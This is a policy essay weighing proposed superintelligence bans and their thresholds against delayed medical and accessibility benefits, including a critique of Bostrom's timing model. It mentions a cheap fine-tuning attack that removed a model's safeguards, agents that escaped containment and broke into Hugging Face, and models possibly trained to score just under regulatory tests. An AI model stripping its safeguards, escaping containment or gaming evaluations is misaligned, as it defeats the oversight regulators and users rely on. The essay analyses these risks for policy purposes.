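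There is a good safety reason to restrict fine-tuning. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models, on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. The model then complied with almost any harmful request. Fine-tuning on harmless data could also weaken its safeguards by accident. A rule that allowed any amount of fine-tuning would therefore let people undo whatever safety work the department required. But a complete bar on fine-tuning stops a company from teaching a model to recognise the speech of someone with dysarthria or follow a hospital's format for radiology reports.

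The 10^25 limit is also low by current standards. By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, had identified more than 30 models above it. Developers of medical tools could still build on smaller general models such as Qwen3-8B, the basis of Neuro-VL, which used about a fifth of the training compute the limit allows.

That room might not last. If the secretary lowered the threshold 2.5-fold a year, to match the gains in training efficiency found in image-recognition research that Aguirre cites, the threshold would reach 10^24 in two and a half years, and Qwen3-8B would then be an advanced system. The secretary could instead raise the threshold as people became confident in stronger models, so the annual adjustment could help or harm the makers of medical tools.

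### Penalties and exemptions

People who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Tom's Guide reports that the prison sentences apply to certain company decision-makers and to individuals outside companies. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit its intellectual property. The department could order a system's owner to disconnect it from the internet, modify it or make it unusable. The sponsors also promise a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as legal action that forces a company to dissolve.

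Schlangen objects that the criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as deliberate violations. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. Suppose a small company's founder has read that the precursor clause may cover current frontier models, and she builds a triage assistant on one anyway. She couldn't easily claim she hadn't noticed the risk. OpenAI can pay lawyers to argue about the meaning of "automate", but a six-person company making an app for stroke patients would probably drop the project.

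A penalty on a large company would also affect the people who depend on it. If OpenAI lost its authorisation, services that other companies run on its models could disappear at short notice, including some that disabled people use every day.

Neither the sponsors' summary nor their release mentions an exemption for medicine, accessibility or academic research. Medical systems such as AlphaFold fall below the compute threshold, so they don't need one. The lack of an exemption matters much more for the general models that clinicians and blind people use.

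### After the elections

Both bills were still in committee after the November midterms, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them and could change the wording. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but President Trump can veto a bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him. He told the UN in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models.

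Landes reports that communities voted on roughly 45 measures about data centres and passed about 33 restrictive ones. Voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, so the results don't show that they want a ban on superintelligence.

Casar has since suggested a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In an interview released on 11 November, he said the bill would be "a really important priority" and might win Republican support. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had already planned a similar bill. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist.

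For patients, a short bill would be a large improvement on the full one, because it could drop the pause and let companies keep fine-tuning and releasing general models. But when the interviewer asked Casar how a ban on self-improvement would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Schlangen notes that this act mentions "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. If the short bill borrowed the trait about accelerating AI research, it would have the same problem with ordinary frontier models.

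### Four other ways to draw the line

ControlAI's draft for the UK would ban AI that could overpower the state. That describes the danger directly, unlike a count of operations, and no doctor's assistant or photo app could come close to doing that. But a company can't easily tell before training a model whether it will have this ability. A regulator would have to test the finished model or rely on predictions, and the result might depend on how many copies the owner runs and what software those copies can use.

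Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would have the U.S. Department of Energy evaluate AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Any company that deployed one without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill doesn't ban superintelligence, but it would require the department to assess whether AI could reach that level and to suggest ways to prevent or manage it, possibly including nationalisation, according to congress.wiki. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent framework to Congress.

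The Hawley-Blumenthal definition of superintelligence is more careful than the Sanders one. According to LegiSletter's *S. 2938*, a system qualifies only if it can operate autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds human cognition across most domains, and might modify itself in ways that get around human control. A chatbot that only answers questions fails the autonomy condition, and so would Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, however much it understood. The definition's weakness is the word "matches", which means it also covers AGI that is autonomous and can modify itself.

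The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but doesn't ban them for their ability. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said that, as a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or pictures or video from text. Under the guidelines, a model trained only to transcribe speech doesn't qualify, even if it took 10^24 operations. Requiring both size and breadth is a sensible way to keep narrow AI out.

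EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer has to test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk, and the Commission can apply the label to a model trained with fewer operations. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a model developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original.

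The strictest limits are in a draft treaty published in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky criticised in 2012. The treaty, intended for a coalition led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Countries would also monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations, so a smaller cluster could hardly exceed the limit unnoticed.

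MIRI's cap applies regardless of a model's purpose, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can tell what the chips are training. But the draft lets the treaty's governing body make exceptions in fields it considers safe, such as medical technology. So the most severe proposal explicitly allows medical exceptions, which the American sponsors' summaries don't.

### How much computing the tools need

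The proposed thresholds run from 10^22 to 10^26, a ten-thousandfold range. Six kinds of system help to show where they fall.

Makers of mammogram-reading software seldom publish their training compute, but it can be roughly estimated. Standard training of ResNet-50, a well-known network for recognising photographs, takes about 3 × 10^18 operations on 1.28 million images. A full-size mammogram has roughly a hundred times as many pixels as those photographs, so training on the same number of mammograms would take about 3 × 10^20 operations. Even if this estimate is a hundred times too low, the software's training compute is still well below 10^25 operations.

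Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 on 256 chips for about 20 days. Running at full speed throughout, the chips would have performed 1.4 × 10^23 operations, but they probably performed a third of that or less.

DNA models are larger. The non-profit Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2 in 2025. They trained it on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all kinds of life, using about 2 × 10^24 operations. It can predict which mutations in a breast cancer gene are harmful. It can't hold a conversation, but its training took about as much computing as Qwen3-8B's.

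A clinical assistant fine-tuned from a frontier model inherits that model's compute. The fine-tuning itself is small. Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 100,000 radiology reports of about 1,000 tokens each (tokens are words or pieces of words), going through them ten times. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

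6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^9 ≈ 1.2 × 10^21

That is about one ten-thousandth of 10^25. Whether a law counts only this number or adds the original model's makes all the difference.

A picture describer such as Be My AI usually involves no extra training, so its training compute is that of the general model it runs on, about 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4. A research agent's training compute is likewise that of its underlying model. Developers rarely publish figures for their newest models, but Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations in 2025, and current frontier models are probably in that range or higher.

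### Running six systems through five rules

The table assumes that a developer wants to release a new version of each system just after the rule takes effect, and that the three systems that use a general model would run on an existing one. "Allowed" means only that the rule doesn't stop the release, and ordinary medical regulation still applies. The entries are judgements about how a regulator would probably apply each text.

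| System | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | UK draft | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | EU AI Act | MIRI draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram reader | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| AlphaFold 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, with monitoring |
| Large DNA model (Evo 2) | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Banned, unless exempted |
| Clinical assistant fine-tuned from a frontier model | Paused | Allowed | Allowed after federal testing | Allowed | Allowed |
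| Picture describer for blind users | Unclear; paused if it needs an unreleased model | Allowed | Allowed, after federal testing if the model is over 10^26 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Research agent | Probably banned | Unclear | Allowed after federal testing | Allowed | Unclear |

Software that reads mammograms would be allowed under every proposed text, and AlphaFold 3 under nearly all of them. Campaigners are therefore right that a competently drafted ban needn't affect the best-proven diagnostic software or the most celebrated tool in biology.

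The proposals give their strangest results for Evo 2, the DNA model. It can't plan, talk or act, but MIRI's treaty would forbid anyone to train another one without an exemption, because its training used twice as much compute as the treaty allows. Evo 2 is below the American bill's compute threshold, but the bill's pause would cover a successor five times larger, because it doesn't consider how broad a model's abilities are. Whether the precursor clause covers Evo 2 depends on how regulators interpret the trait about biochemical weapons. The sponsors complain that AI can "create never-before-seen viruses". They may be thinking of a 2025 experiment in which Brian Hie of Stanford and the Arc Institute and his colleagues used Evo models to design about 300 viruses that attack bacteria, of which 16 worked. Doctors might one day use such viruses against infections that resist antibiotics. Evo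 2's developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data, but a cautious regulator might still want to examine it.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in 2025, already regulated biological models by compute. It set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but only 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded the lower threshold. The separate threshold at least shows that this kind of model had been considered, and reporting a training run is a much smaller burden on a researcher than cancelling it.

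The rules differ most on the clinical assistant and the picture describer. The American pause would stop the assistant's developer from fine-tuning at all, while the EU would count the fine-tuning as far too small to matter. The entries for both systems also take the lenient view of the precursor clause. On Schlangen's reading, the American bill would ban both tools outright if their developers used one of today's strongest models, even though neither tool does AI research. The UK draft could have the same effect, but only if a regulator decided that the underlying model could overpower the state.

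Whether the proposed texts would prohibit a research agent depends almost entirely on what it researches. An agent like Robin reads papers on eye disease and suggests drugs. With different instructions, the same agent could read papers on machine learning and suggest ways to build better models, which the American bill is meant to stop. MIRI's treaty would let people keep using existing models but would prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, so someone would have to check what the agent was working on.

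### Repairs to the precursor clause

American law has a well-tested way to control a precursor that is also a medicine. Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, can be used to make methamphetamine. Since 2006, federal law has required shops to keep it behind the counter, limit how much each customer can buy and check identification. People with colds can still get it. The law names the substances and sets quantities, so a pharmacist knows what to do.

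The precursor clause could work similarly if it dropped "could lead to" and specified how to measure each trait. For example, it might cover systems that complete a stated share of a fixed set of research tasks without help, rather than any system with the capacity to "greatly accelerate" AI research. METR and others already run tests of this kind. The department would have to keep replacing the tests, because they become outdated quickly and companies might train models to score just below the limit. Still, a developer could at least find out whether the clause covered its system.

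The bill could also penalise certain uses of the ability. A company that ran a frontier model on its own AI research would need permission, while a hospital that used the same model to draft letters would not. Campaigners would object that the dangerous model would still exist, and someone could steal it or turn it to other uses. This objection is serious, so a rule about use would probably also have to require strict security from the company that keeps the model.

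The law could keep prison for recklessness for people who hide a system or ignore a direct order. Anyone else could ask the department for a ruling and be safe from prosecution until it replied. The staff would be busy in the early months, but that protection would make the delay less of a burden on small companies.

### Exemptions for medicine and fine-tuning

An exemption for "medical AI" would be easy to abuse, because any frontier developer could say its next model was for curing cancer. Several already make this claim. An exemption based on training data would be harder to exploit. A law could exempt systems trained almost entirely on scans, protein structures or other non-language data, as the Commission's guidelines nearly do, and deal with risky biological models separately. That would protect mammogram readers, AlphaFold and its successors, and many other future tools.

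The EU Act also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. That covers a university's DNA model, but only until a company wants to sell the result to hospitals. Co-Scientist wouldn't qualify because it is built on Google's Gemini models, which also serve the public.

Fine-tuning needs its own rule. The EU's one-third limit would let through nearly every medical assistant, but it would also allow the 20-cent attack that Qi and colleagues described, which used hardly any computing. A better exemption would let a company fine-tune a released model for a stated purpose if it then repeated a short set of safety tests and the results were no worse. The model's owner could run those tests automatically for its customers. Developers who use models that anyone can download would have to arrange the tests themselves, and a regulator would find it much harder to check that they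 had.

### Licences for particular uses

To treat cancer, hospitals keep radioactive material that could contaminate a city centre. Their licences restrict what they use it for, who handles it and how they store it. A law could treat strong general models similarly. A hospital group might have access to a model that the public couldn't use, provided that the model was limited to reading records and answering questions, kept logs, and couldn't run code or reach the open internet.

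This would suit clinics like Penda's, where the AI only comments on a clinician's notes. It would also let clinics switch to a better model without waiting for a general release. The cost would fall hardest on small and poor health services, unless the model's supplier held the licence for all of them.

Accessibility is harder to license by use, because a blind person may ask an app about anything. The licence would have to specify what the app can do instead. It could, for example, let the app describe any image and answer any question about it, but not operate other software. Aguirre's idea of regulating passive systems more lightly would have a similar effect. Such a licence would do little for someone who can't use their hands and needs the AI to operate software for them.

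### Tests of autonomy

Campaigners mostly fear systems that act on their own, and limiting a ban to those systems would reduce several of these problems. The Hawley-Blumenthal definition shows how a legislator might write such a limit. Chatbots and tools that read scans or describe pictures would be exempt, however much compute was used to train them. The rule would also let developers make Scientist AI as knowledgeable as they could.

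People can turn a chatbot into an agent after its training, which the sponsors' original phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" would have covered. Without such wording, a company could sell a model as a chatbot and leave its customers to build the agent, but with it, nearly every strong chatbot counts as autonomous again. A law could instead test the model with the best available agent software attached, but that would also put the strongest chatbots back under the ban.

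A law could regulate the agent instead of the model. It might limit how long an agent can run before a person approves its next step, which accounts it can use and how many copies can work together. A booking agent for a paralysed person would need only a few minutes, one browser and the user's confirmation before it paid for anything. The swarm that broke into Hugging Face had hundreds of agents, and a limit on numbers would at least have made a swarm that size illegal. The limit would be easiest to enforce on models that run in their developer's data centre and hardest on models that people download and run on their own machines.

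Drug discovery is still the hard case. Anthropic used about 950 agents for 21 hours to search for enzymes, far more than any sensible limit for a booking agent would allow. A law could license such projects one by one, as governments already license laboratories that work with dangerous germs, and require someone to check that the agents stayed on biology. The checker would need access to the agents' logs and enough expertise to recognise AI research. A large company could afford this more easily than a university group looking for a treatment for a rare disease.

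## Weighing delayed cures against the risk a ban is meant to avert

Even a carefully drafted ban would delay any benefits that only superintelligence could provide, and some people would die waiting. Supporters of a ban accept this because they think superintelligence might kill everyone.

Opponents of a ban count the people who would die while cures are delayed. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, but many of them are people no AI would have saved, or people an existing drug or a permitted AI tool could save. Supporters point to the chance of extinction, which threatens everyone alive, but a ban should get credit only for how much it reduces that chance. If scientists learned nothing during a ten-year ban and then built the same system, the ban would mostly have postponed the danger.

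### Bostrom's surgery

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced many people to the dangers of the technology, published a careful argument against waiting too long in February 2026. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during surgery but will die soon without it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replies that everyone alive today will die within a few decades anyway if nobody builds it.

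He counts only people who are already alive. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" questions, such as whether AI systems have moral status, and says the analysis does not on its own support any policy.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. After a successful launch, he assumes medicine would hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People with that risk would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

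(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The Brazilian press report *Todos morrem mesmo* (Exame, 2026) explained that a launch could be mathematically justified even if it destroyed humanity in 96 cases out of 100. Bostrom has since said that calling such a risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading, because the model shows only the effect on average life expectancy.

Bostrom's 97% threshold depends on the 1,400-year figure. He repeated that figure on a podcast in November 2026 and suggested it might be conservative, but IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* points out that he offers no clinical evidence for it. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, his threshold would fall to 33%.

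The 97% figure also doesn't apply to a temporary ban, because only people who die during the delay would lose the extra centuries of life, whereas everyone would lose them if superintelligence were never launched.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's timing model deals with delay. Each year of waiting, some people die before the launch, but safety research makes the launch less dangerous. His solution amounts to launching once the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

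(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at one in 40, or 2.5% a year. The table gives some of his results for the best delay.

| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
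| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays make sense in this model only if the starting risk is high and research reduces it fairly slowly. If research is very fast, the wait is short, and if it achieves almost nothing, waiting does little good.

Bostrom then adds refinements that change the best delay. When the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grows from eight months to 2.6 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best delay falls to zero. If people also dislike gambling with their lives, it becomes 1.1 years.

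The assumed death rate matters more than any of these refinements. If 2.5% of 8.2 billion people died each year, that would be about 200 million deaths, more than three times the real number. The rate is too high because it treats the risk of death as the same at every age. Most people die old, so a population with an average of 40 years left loses far fewer than one in 40 people in the next year.

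The real death rate is about 0.76% a year. With that rate, Bostrom's formula implies waiting until the risk has fallen to about 6%, compared with 19% using his own figure. The best delay in the example becomes about 11 years. That is slightly too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but allowing for this still gives nine or ten years. So on Bostrom's own terms, a decade-long ban could be in the interests of people alive today if the starting risk is as high as 20%.

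Bostrom's most elaborate model separates the time before anyone can build the system from a pause after it exists. He assumes that safety research would speed up enormously once researchers could study the real system, reducing the risk by 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the next twelve months. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to hurry towards the system and then pause for about a year, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His reasoning is close to Ball's objection that researchers can't prove superintelligence safe without building some of it.

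But those rates are guesses, and the model treats the system as harmless until launch. A system dangerous enough to need a pause may also be dangerous while people study it. OpenAI's agents had not been launched as a superintelligence when they escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face.

### What Bostrom's critics say

Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, where many readers objected to it. Jan Kulveit argued that the paper's surgery comparison ignores what the patient wants. He said people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and a count of healthy years leaves most of that out. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting, while concern for elderly parents favours hurrying. He said the interests of living people might be one voice in a "moral parliament", and that he was working out what those interests would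 favour.

Kulveit also expected people to quote the paper as a general case for speed, regardless of its caveats. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, headed his summary of the paper in the newsletter *Import AI 445* "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar complaint more angrily in *Full speed ahead!*. He calls the restriction to living people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and then describe it as only a calculation. Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He thinks most ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000. He cites no survey to support this, but few people would accept a 97% risk.

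One LessWrong reader tested how much the results depend on selfishness. In the example with a 20% starting risk, launching superintelligence after eight months gives people an expected 1,120 years of life. People willing to give up a tenth of that for later generations could wait 11 years and still expect 1,008. The same reader found that one of Bostrom's longer delays should have been about 31 years instead of 14.

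Another reader asked why Bostrom hadn't estimated the chance that medicine would greatly extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom says such a breakthrough would change his answer. If people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most of them would still be alive then. But he doubts medicine would improve that quickly. In the discussion, he said longevity research had been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

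### A break-even formula

Bostrom's main models leave out anything permitted AI might achieve during the delay, but a simpler calculation can include it. Suppose a ban delays superintelligence by D years, and m people die each year. Superintelligence would have saved a share s of them whom permitted AI could not save, and each would have lived l more years. People would therefore lose D × m × s × l years of life to the delay.

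Extinction would cost N × L years, where N is the world's population and L is the average number of years people have left. The delay is worth it if it reduces the probability of extinction by more than

(D × m × s × l) / (N × L)

For example, if a ban delayed cures by ten years, and those cures would have averted 25% of the 62 million deaths each year and added 20 years of life per death averted, the delay would lose 3.1 billion years of life. Extinction would lose 328 billion, assuming 8.2 billion people with an average of 40 years left. To offset the loss from the delay, the ban would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.9 percentage points. If the cures would have averted only 5% of deaths, the required reduction would be about 0.2 points.

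The population figures are reasonably solid. The United Nations put the world's population at 8.2 billion in 2024, and its growth since then hardly affects the result. Forty years is probably a little low, because people who have reached 30 can expect to live past the global average of 73. Using 45 would lower the answer from 0.95 points to 0.84. The length of the delay, the share and the years gained are guesses. The table shows how the answer changes with two of them.

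| Length of delay | s = 5% | s = 25% | s = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 0.9 points |
| 10 years | 0.2 points | 0.9 points | 1.9 points |
| 20 years | 0.4 points | 1.9 points | 3.8 points |

A share of 25% means 15.5 million lives a year. That is about equal to all cancer deaths worldwide plus more than a quarter of deaths from heart disease and stroke. For the share to be that high, permitted AI would have to be unable to prevent any of these deaths. Cheap pills already prevent many heart attacks and strokes in people who can get them, so 25% seems high for the first decade.

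Someone who expects superintelligence to end ageing would put the share near 100% and the years gained at over a thousand. But everyone would then also lose those extra centuries in an extinction, so the two large numbers roughly cancel. This leaves D × m / N, the share of people who die during the delay, which is about 7.6% for ten years. So even if medicine advances as much as Bostrom hopes, a ten-year ban would be worth it if it reduced the risk of extinction by about eight percentage points.

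Medical evidence can help us estimate s, but it is almost no help in estimating the danger of superintelligence or how long a ban would last. If rentosertib or another drug from specialised AI turns out to save lives, s falls, because patients would get that benefit even under a ban. If drugs aimed at AI-chosen targets keep failing in phase 2, s rises only if the obstacle is a shortage of intelligence rather than of experimental data. Slow trials don't make the delay less harmful, because a drug discovered ten years later still reaches patients about ten years later.

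The formula slightly understates the case for a ban because it leaves out the benefit of postponing a catastrophe. If superintelligence is going to kill everyone, people would rather it happened ten years later. With a 25% share and a risk above about 4%, those ten years would justify the delay even if nobody made the system any safer.

This calculation also leaves out benefits that don't save lives, including most of what AI does for disabled people. If superintelligence would make each year of life a tenth better for 500 million disabled people, beyond what permitted AI could do, the cut in risk needed to justify a ban would rise from 0.9 to 1.1 percentage points. Many disability advocates reject this kind of calculation because it treats a year lived with a disability as worth less than a year lived without one.

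### Whether a ban would reduce the risk

Nobody can measure the probability that superintelligence would cause extinction. Someone who puts it at 0.1% should reject the ten-year ban in the example, because even removing the whole risk would not outweigh the delayed cures. For someone who puts it at 10%, the ban would be justified if it removed about a tenth of the risk.

A delay could also leave people exposed to other dangers for longer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that a well-behaved superintelligence could protect people from threats such as engineered viruses, so delay reduces the total risk only if AI is dangerous enough compared with those other threats. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed these risks against each other and found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent from AI, and that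 developers who cared only about their own survival should accept more.

A ban might also backfire. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen, including secret projects and a sudden leap in capability when the ban ends, because chips and algorithms would have kept improving in the meantime. Suppose a ban is equally likely to hold, cutting the risk by three points, or to push the work into secret, raising the risk by one point. The average benefit would be one point, which only just passes the test for a 25% share.

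### Future generations and other omissions

The largest omission is people who haven't been born. About 130 million babies are born each year. Counting only those born in the next century would add roughly 950 billion years of life to what extinction would destroy, and the required cut in risk would fall from 0.9 points to about 0.24. Bostrom notes that his earlier work found very long delays could be justified if future people count.

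One of his defenders on LessWrong replied that people don't act as if they care much about the distant future, since they have fewer children than ever and keep burning cheap fossil fuels. The defender also argued that if trillions of possible people count fully, the interests of everyone alive today count for almost nothing. That is a good objection to arguments that depend on trillions of people, but counting only the next century's births still cuts the threshold by about three-quarters. People can also care more about their own parents than about strangers in 2100 and still think it would be terrible if nobody were alive then.

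The formula can count a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity as a tenth of an extinction, but it can't account for lost freedom. Several of Bostrom's readers feared that whoever controlled a superintelligence could dominate everyone else permanently, perhaps leaving many people worse off than dead. Bostrom sees dangers on both sides, since a hostile superintelligence might not kill everyone, and governments might need a powerful system of surveillance and control to enforce a ban.

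Access to the cures could be very unequal. If only 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average human lifespan would rise by about four hours, although everyone would have shared the risk. Unequal access lowers s, because superintelligence would save fewer people. Opponents of a ban can fairly answer that many drugs eventually become cheap, so a ten-year delay in rich countries probably means a similar delay in poor ones.

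Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. By his formula, if research removes a tenth of the risk each year, an 80-year-old with roughly a 5% chance of dying each year should want a launch once the risk is down to 32%. A 45-year-old with a 0.3% chance should want to wait until it is about 2%. The man with terminal lung cancer who appealed to Ansari might accept a risk above 80%, but only if a successful launch cured him at once, as the model assumes. Giving extra weight to the worst-off is a serious argument for speed if the cures would reach them, but they might not, since many of the worst-off still can't get a wheelchair.

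### Consent

The patient in Bostrom's comparison can refuse the operation. Häggström thinks people should have a similar choice about superintelligence, and that developers should need the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building it. He calls Bostrom's silence on consent shockingly elitist. Bostrom told Kulveit that analysing a choice doesn't settle who should make it, and that the real decision will probably come from less than ideal processes.

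Opponents of a ban can also appeal to consent, because a healthy majority could vote for a delay that leads to the deaths of a sick minority. On LessWrong, one reader argued that slowing medicine isn't the same as harming patients, since nobody can sue a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure. Another replied that a ban is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head. That comparison would be fair if the surgeon already knew how to operate, but nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely or whether it would provide the cures. Building it would also impose the risk on people who had refused the treatment.

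### Whether anyone would lift the ban

The formula assumes that the ban ends on time. Bostrom compares the people who would have to end it to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. They could always decide to wait one more day. Old and very sick people rarely run governments, so the people in charge might always be young and healthy enough to wait. If a ten-year ban had a 20% chance of lasting 50 years, the expected delay would be 18 years, and the required cut in risk would rise from 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points.

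Past restrictions on technology have varied in how long they lasted. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they began to resume them under safety rules after a conference the following year. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and a president didn't order the ban's repeal until 2025.

Supporters of a pause reply that they don't want to give up superintelligence for ever. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a treaty with no end date, seem to favour building it eventually. One LessWrong reader said a pause should end when the world agrees either that the system is safe or that the risk is worth taking. Sanders and Casar's bill calls its ban permanent, though a later Congress could repeal it.

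How easily a pause or ban could end depends on who imposes it. Bostrom thinks a company that pauses for safety work while it is ahead of its competitors is the least likely to stop for good, because its pause ends when one of them catches up. But such leads are now only months long. He thinks an international prohibition is more likely to become permanent, since strict enforcement would leave nowhere for the work to continue. Campaigners want strict international enforcement because a ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to carry on.
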